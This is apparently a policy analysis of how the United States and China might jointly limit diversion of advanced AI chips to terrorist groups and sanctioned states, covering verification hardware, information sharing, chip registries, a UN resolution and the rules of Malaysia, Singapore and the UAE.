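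### Checks that neither side controls alone

Jointly designed hardware might overcome some of this distrust. Scher and Thiergart describe a separate security processor that would sit beside an AI chip, inside a case that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. One version could take less than two years to design and test, and owners could add it to chips they already have. Ansari reports a recommendation to base such a processor on published designs, like OpenTitan, which engineers in both countries could examine.

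Publishing a design doesn't prove that a particular device follows it. Arms control researchers have a partial solution for radiation detectors, and the same method could also work here. The two sides build many identical devices, and the inspecting side randomly chooses some to take apart and others to install. If the other side had altered a tenth of the devices, inspectors who took ten apart would have about a 65 per cent chance of finding an altered one. This assumes that they could recognise the alteration, which they might not be able to do in something as complicated as a processor.

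Bucknall and colleagues think verification is a suitable subject for rivals to research together, though they warn that one side could put a back door in anything the two build jointly. They cite the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. The two governments had signed a treaty limiting such explosions in 1974 but disagreed about how to measure them. The experiment helped them agree on methods, and the treaty took effect in 1990. American and Chinese officials could test location checks in the same way, by placing a few hundred chips in a third country and having a team try to cheat.

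A neutral body in a third country could keep raw data from both governments. It might run the servers that query the chips and report only that a chip had failed to respond or seemed to be in the wrong place. Scher similarly suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve search warrants. This would guard against both lax domestic policing and foreign interference. But the server operator would need staff and equipment that neither government had compromised, and both have capable spies.

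Each government could run its own server near chips in a country such as Malaysia and time the chips' replies itself, so neither would have to trust the other's measurements. Both would still need to trust the key inside each chip, and Malaysia would have to allow both servers.

International inspectors already work in Taiwan, even though the two governments dispute its status. Taiwan is not a member of the IAEA, but it accepts the agency's nuclear inspections through an arrangement with the agency and the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for chips, since a registry that left out TSMC's factories would miss the place where most advanced chips are made. Beijing might refuse any arrangement that seemed to treat Taiwan as a separate country.

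Because every method has weaknesses, many proposals combine several. If three independent checks each had a 50 per cent chance of detecting a diversion, a smuggler would have a one-in-eight chance of escaping all three. But if the same ministry ran the registry, escorted the inspectors and chose the cameras, the checks would not be independent. A single corrupt official could defeat all three, and the chance of escape might be closer to one in two. Customs records from a third country, a tip from an employee and a server run by the other side would add more protection than another report from the same ministry.

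Ansari cites an estimate that the more ambitious hardware, with governance features built into chips, would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. He also warns that the methods most useful for verifying a treaty are the least mature.

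## What arrangement could work?

The United States and China could do a lot to limit chip diversion before they trust each other enough to share trackers or inspect data centres. At a minimum, each government could enforce its own rules at its own ports. At most, the two could ask the United Nations to require every country to keep large numbers of chips from non-state groups.

Researchers have proposed some of the arrangements in between. Others are extrapolations from what governments already do about nuclear material or the misuse of AI models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) sets out a detailed plan for a Secure Chips Agreement, whose members would export large quantities of leading chips only to countries that an international AI agency had found compliant with its safety rules. The table lists the arrangements from least to most demanding.

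| Arrangement | Origin | What each government reveals | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate national measures | Hendrycks and colleagues | Almost nothing | Existing export laws |
| Exchange of warnings | Chan, for misuse of AI models; the chip version is an extrapolation | Names of suspects, and sometimes how it found them | A named office on each side |
| Coordinated checks in third countries | Extrapolation from checks that Singapore has allowed | Which companies it suspects | The host country's consent |
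| Common standard for customer checks | Extrapolation from the nuclear suppliers' rules | How its companies screen buyers | Matching licence conditions |
| Linked registries | Belfield and Scher and colleagues propose chip tracking; linking two national registries is an extrapolation | Some serial numbers and owners | Reporting laws and a go-between |
| Security Council resolution | Extrapolation from Resolution 1540 | A written report on its own laws | Nine votes and no veto |

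### Acting separately

Bucknall and colleagues distinguish coordination, in which governments pursue a common goal independently, from collaboration, in which they work on it together. Separate national measures are the loosest kind of coordination. Washington would license Nvidia's chips, Beijing would license Huawei's, and each would refuse sales to terrorists for its own reasons.

In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026), MacCarthy and Schonander recommend a "parallel" approach to the AI dialogue, a word they borrow from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. Neither government would make its precautions depend on the other's, so neither could accuse the other of breaking a bargain. But MacCarthy and Schonander would keep export controls out of the dialogue, so a parallel effort on chips would have to happen in another forum or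 without one.

Washington would gain some protection against the resale of Ascend chips, and Beijing could act without recognising any American rule. Both governments already have the necessary laws. However, neither would know how hard the other was trying. A group could also buy from whichever country's sellers asked fewer questions, a problem Zheng calls "security arbitrage".

### Exchanging warnings

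Chan's proposal to share information about misuse of AI models could extend to chips. Company names, directors, addresses and serial numbers would be useful to share, because each government may see a different part of a smuggling operation. For instance, American suppliers know who ordered the servers, while Chinese banks may know who paid for them. Comparing financial evidence would have some precedent, since Bucknall and colleagues mention agreements between the two countries to combat money laundering through cryptocurrency.

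Warnings could go through the two commerce ministries' export control exchange or existing police contacts, rather than the AI incident channel, which is meant for serious incidents.

A precise warning can expose its source. If American officials told Beijing that a certain man would collect 125 servers from a warehouse on Friday, Chinese officials might infer that Washington was reading his messages or had an informant at the warehouse. The Americans could protect the source by sending only the name of the company involved, or by waiting until public trade records supported the suspicion, but the servers might be gone before Chinese officials could act.

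Even friendly governments hold back information from each other. Singapore's police began investigating Megaspeed in February 2025. The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences* (2026) reports that Singapore learned of American interest in the company only on 24 June, when BIS officers carried out a check at the company. According to the newspaper's *What is Super Micro, the firm named in Singapore’s AI chips probe?*, Singapore repeatedly asked the US Justice Department and the FBI from September for information about the server maker Super Micro, but received little. Super Micro says it has answered all of Singapore's requests and that Megaspeed was never its customer.

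Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, declined to speculate about the American reasons but said law enforcement agencies often have grounds for withholding information, according to CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions*. An ongoing criminal investigation could be one. Washington would presumably be even more guarded with Beijing.

A government could also use a warning to hurt a commercial rival. Beijing might name a reseller that was winning customers from a Huawei distributor, or Washington might name a data centre that had just chosen Huawei. Suppliers and banks could drop the company before anyone had checked the claim. To make such misuse harder, the two governments could agree to investigate before acting, let the company answer, and record how many of each side's warnings proved correct. A government that was often wrong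 would lose credibility, though perhaps only after several companies had lost their business.

### Coordinated checks and a common standard

In a coordinated check, American and Chinese officials would each report their suspicions to the country where the chips were, and that country's own officers would visit the reseller or data centre. Washington would gain access to some Chinese evidence, and Beijing would not have to accept an American inspection as legitimate. However, the host country might act slowly or be unwilling to offend either government. Avellar and Grunewald's proposal for accredited auditors could supply trained staff, but Beijing would probably reject auditors accredited only by BIS.

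Singapore already allows the American half of this arrangement. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said in November 2026 that his government could facilitate more American checks on companies there (The Straits Times, *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*). A week later he said the two countries were working on a mechanism "where America can do its own enforcement" (The Straits Times, *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*).

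A common supplier standard would work more like the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Nvidia, AMD, Huawei and the server builders would ask every large buyer who owns it, what it would use the chips for and where it would keep them. They would also require these buyers to report any resale. Belfield notes that between six and 59 manufacturers make each type of item on the group's list, whereas many steps in making AI chips involve only one to three companies. The standard would therefore need agreement from only a few chipmakers, but thousands of small resellers would also have to follow it.

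Regulators and companies already ask some of these questions. Under the November rule, BIS expects exporters to keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including who indirectly owns them, according to National Law Review. Nvidia makes its cloud partners supply some information about their customers and limits Chinese business to 49 per cent of their services, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*.

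Beijing would never tell Huawei to treat Chinese ownership as a warning sign, so a joint standard would have to leave ownership out and focus on terrorist and criminal links. Both governments would benefit because their careful exporters would lose fewer orders to careless ones. But if either government enforced the standard loosely, its companies would pick up customers that the other country's companies had refused.

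### Linked registries

Belfield would start a registry for the United States and its allies with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Everyone who later held a chip would report its transfer. If the chip disappeared, the last recorded holder would be responsible, so each seller would have a reason to choose its buyers carefully. Scher and colleagues would go further and put the United States and China jointly in charge of a council that would oversee chip tracking in all member countries.

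A more modest design would let each government keep its own registry. If Malaysian customs officers found a suspicious server, a neutral office could check its serial number and declared owner against both registries. Each registry would return only yes or no. Washington and Beijing would both learn about stolen or resold chips without seeing each other's full list.

Serial numbers can still reveal how many chips a company has made. During the Second World War, Allied statisticians estimated German tank production from the numbers on captured tanks. If Huawei numbered its chips in order from one, and American officials saw five numbers at random, the highest being 200,000, they could estimate that Huawei had made about 240,000 chips. Huawei would need to use random numbers to prevent this, and Beijing might refuse anyway. The registries would also miss chips that changed hands before the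 registries were set up.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) goes beyond record-keeping and suggests that members of a future agreement could jointly limit how far AI capabilities spread to non-members. It also suggests that devices attached to chips could confirm that non-member buyers kept to the agreed uses. That would require much more trust in the hardware than a yes-or-no query does.

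### A Security Council resolution

A resolution on chips could copy the method of Resolution 1540, which leaves each country to pass and enforce its own laws. Beijing has accepted this approach before. Zheng wants to use the United Nations to clarify what countries must do to prevent the misuse and spread of AI, but does not propose a resolution on chips.

A resolution on chips would give Washington a legal basis for requests to countries that reject American sanctions, and Beijing a rule it had voted on. Russia could veto the text, or demand a passage against unilateral export controls in exchange for its vote. Resolution 1540 affirms that nonproliferation "should not hamper international cooperation in materials, equipment and technology for peaceful purposes" (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). China might well want the same words in the chip resolution, and could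 then cite them against the November rule.

The Council would also have to decide what counts as a large holding. A limit of 750 H100s would leave a terrorist group free to own 700, while a limit of 16 would cover many university laboratories. A better rule would forbid supplying any number of chips for terrorist purposes and use the limit only to decide which buyers had to register. Enforcement would probably be slow. In August 2025, political deadlock was still preventing the committee for Resolution 1540 from filling its vacant expert posts.

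### What Malaysia, Singapore and the UAE require

Malaysia does not require a licence to import AI chips. Since July 2025 it has required a permit to export American AI chips or ship them through the country, according to the trade ministry (MITI) statement *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025). Anyone who suspects that the chips will be used for a restricted activity must notify the ministry at least 30 days before shipping them.

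The legal text is narrower than this suggests. Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips* explains that the duty applies only if the exporter knows or has reason to suspect a link to weapons of mass destruction or their delivery systems. A shipment to an ordinary Chinese technology company might therefore not trigger it. But the directive is not limited to American chips, so it could cover an Ascend. A permit application must include a re-export licence from the country the chips came from, which for Nvidia's chips means one from BIS.

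Malaysian data centres have not had to disclose their customers, and people in the industry estimate that about half the country's capacity serves the Chinese market. The government plans to make them declare their electricity use and the number of GPUs they import. The GPU requirement will cover only those under American export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). Ministers expect to present a data centre bill in 2027. Confidentiality agreements will be an obstacle, and a company that only rents out space and power may not know who ultimately uses the servers.

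Singapore enforces only its own export law, which requires permits for listed military and dual-use goods and for anything meant for weapons of mass destruction. Wong says his government knows how data centres in Singapore use their advanced chips, but those chips are a small part of the trade. Singapore accounted for 22 per cent of Nvidia's reported chip revenue, but buyers used only 1 per cent of the chips there.

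A 2021 law in the United Arab Emirates requires permits for the export, re-export and transit of goods that can be used for weapons. The stricter rules on the country's data centres come mainly from American licences. In May 2025 the UAE promised the United States that it would bring its security rules closer to American ones and protect American technology from diversion. That November the US Commerce Department allowed the Emirati company G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips, provided it met security and reporting conditions.

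### Why these countries might resist

Data centres and cloud computing accounted for RM123.5 billion (about $30 billion), more than a third, of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026. The bank CIMB estimated that the November rule could reduce Malaysia's economic growth in 2027 by up to 0.19 percentage points, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. That is a small loss for the country, but much of it would fall on Johor and on companies with Chinese customers.

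The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* (2026) quotes analysts who expect American cloud companies to gain market share because they are largely exempt from the new licences. A Malaysian minister could reasonably suspect that a rule written by the United States and China would favour American and Chinese companies.

Belfield admits that his agreement could look like another unfair division between countries that are allowed to have a technology and countries that are not, and that the UAE and Saudi Arabia could object if it limited their supply of chips. Resentment over such a division weakened the nuclear treaty.

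So far the governments concerned have mostly cooperated. The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026) reports that Malaysia's second finance minister said "We will comply" with the American rules, and that its trade ministry arranged for data centre operators to be told not to host the seven companies BIS had just blacklisted. But Malaysia also wants Washington to name the companies that plan to bring GPUs into the country, so that it can monitor them. A joint American and Chinese arrangement could provide this information, along with a reliable supply of chips for countries that carried out the checks. It might also spare Malaysia from choosing between two sets of rules, provided the host countries had a say in writing it.

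### A thousand chips for a terrorist group

In a hypothetical case, a reseller in Johor has 1,000 H100s in 125 servers, worth about $31 million. It offers them to a local company that claims to be starting a chatbot business. The company is a front for a group on the Security Council's list of al-Qaida and Islamic State affiliates. With these chips, the group could run roughly 60 to 125 copies of a large open-weight model.

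Under separate national measures, the reseller needs a BIS licence even to sell the servers within Malaysia, but a dishonest reseller would not apply. Malaysia's permit rule doesn't help while the servers stay in the country. Chinese police have arrested a member of the group and found a payment to the front company, but they have no duty to tell anyone abroad, so the sale probably goes ahead.

If the two governments exchange warnings, the Chinese police send the company's name and the date of the payment to Washington. BIS traces the order to the reseller and tells Nvidia to stop supplying it. Malaysia, unlike either government, can seize the servers because United Nations sanctions oblige it to freeze the group's assets, but it needs evidence that the company belongs to the group. After allegations in November that tenants of Malaysian data centres had re-exported chips, the trade minister,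 Johari Abdul Ghani, asked for shipping documents and said "We cannot simply accuse", according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*. The Chinese police would have to let him see the payment record.

Speed would also matter, because a warning can lead police to the sellers but come too late to stop the chips. In the Singapore fraud case of 2025, an anonymous tip led police to raid 22 places on 26 February and charge three men the next day. CNA's *Probe on Nvidia exports* reports that the servers had gone to Malaysia by then, and that Singapore's law minister said his country had "no visibility beyond our borders".

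With coordinated checks, the United States gives Malaysia the serial numbers and China gives it the payment record. Malaysian officers inspect the warehouse without notice, use attestation to confirm that the chips are real, and hold the servers while they investigate the buyer. They tell both governments only whether they found the chips. This gives the best chance of stopping the sale, as long as the Chinese police have found the payment, Malaysia acts within days, and nobody in its ministries warns the reseller.

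### The same chips for Russia or Iran

If the buyer is a Russian state company, the exchange of warnings fails first. Beijing does not recognise American sanctions on Russia, so Chinese police have no reason to report the payment. American officials would not want to send the company's name to Beijing either, since someone there might pass it to Moscow.

A coordinated check would become an American request to Malaysia. In May 2024 Malaysia's home minister told US Treasury officials that Malaysia recognised only Security Council sanctions. Malaysia might still act under its own permit rule if the company made missiles or nuclear weapons and the servers were about to leave the country. Malaysia would then ask for an American re-export licence, which Washington would refuse. That would stop the shipment without China's help.

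If the buyer were an Iranian state company, the outcome would depend on whether Malaysia sided with Washington or Beijing over which United Nations sanctions are in force. For some buyers, such as a missile maker, Malaysia's own rule might again determine the outcome.

Cooperation is harder when nobody knows at first who the buyer works for. Suppose both governments ask Malaysia to check an unknown company, and it turns out to be working for a Russian arms maker. China would withdraw, but it would already have learned how the United States noticed the company. The two governments could promise in advance not to pass such information to a buyer, but the United States could hardly check whether China kept the promise.

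### Would an arrangement legitimise what each side opposes?

American critics could object that an agreement about terrorists would make diversion to China seem acceptable. If Washington later complained about a Chinese buyer, a Malaysian official could answer that the agreement did not mention such buyers. The two governments could prevent this by stating that the agreement left their own export controls unchanged. MacCarthy and Schonander cite Chris McGuire, who wants tighter controls on China but does not think they rule out cooperation on AI safety.

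Every joint case would still take time that BIS's few officers abroad could spend investigating smuggling to China. This is a good reason to keep the number of joint cases small, but not to refuse them all.

Chinese critics could object that Beijing would be helping to enforce American controls. This objection is not very convincing when the buyer is on a United Nations list, since China would be carrying out a Security Council decision, or when the chips are Huawei's, since China would be enforcing its own law. It is much stronger against linked registries. Most of the chips in them would be American, and a query about a terrorist's supplier could also lead BIS to that supplier's Chinese customers. The agreement could forbid BIS to use the information to trace those customers, but BIS officers would still have seen it.

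In 2024, Belfield answered the Chinese objection by arguing that his agreement would at least give China a way to regain access to advanced chips, whereas existing controls cut it off completely. That argument is weaker now because Washington has approved sales of hundreds of thousands of H200s without asking China to join an agreement, which leaves the United States with less to offer.

The agreement might answer both sets of critics with one sentence stating that it neither endorses nor limits any country's own export controls. The United States could still prosecute people who smuggle chips to Chinese companies, and China could still object to those prosecutions as long-arm jurisdiction.
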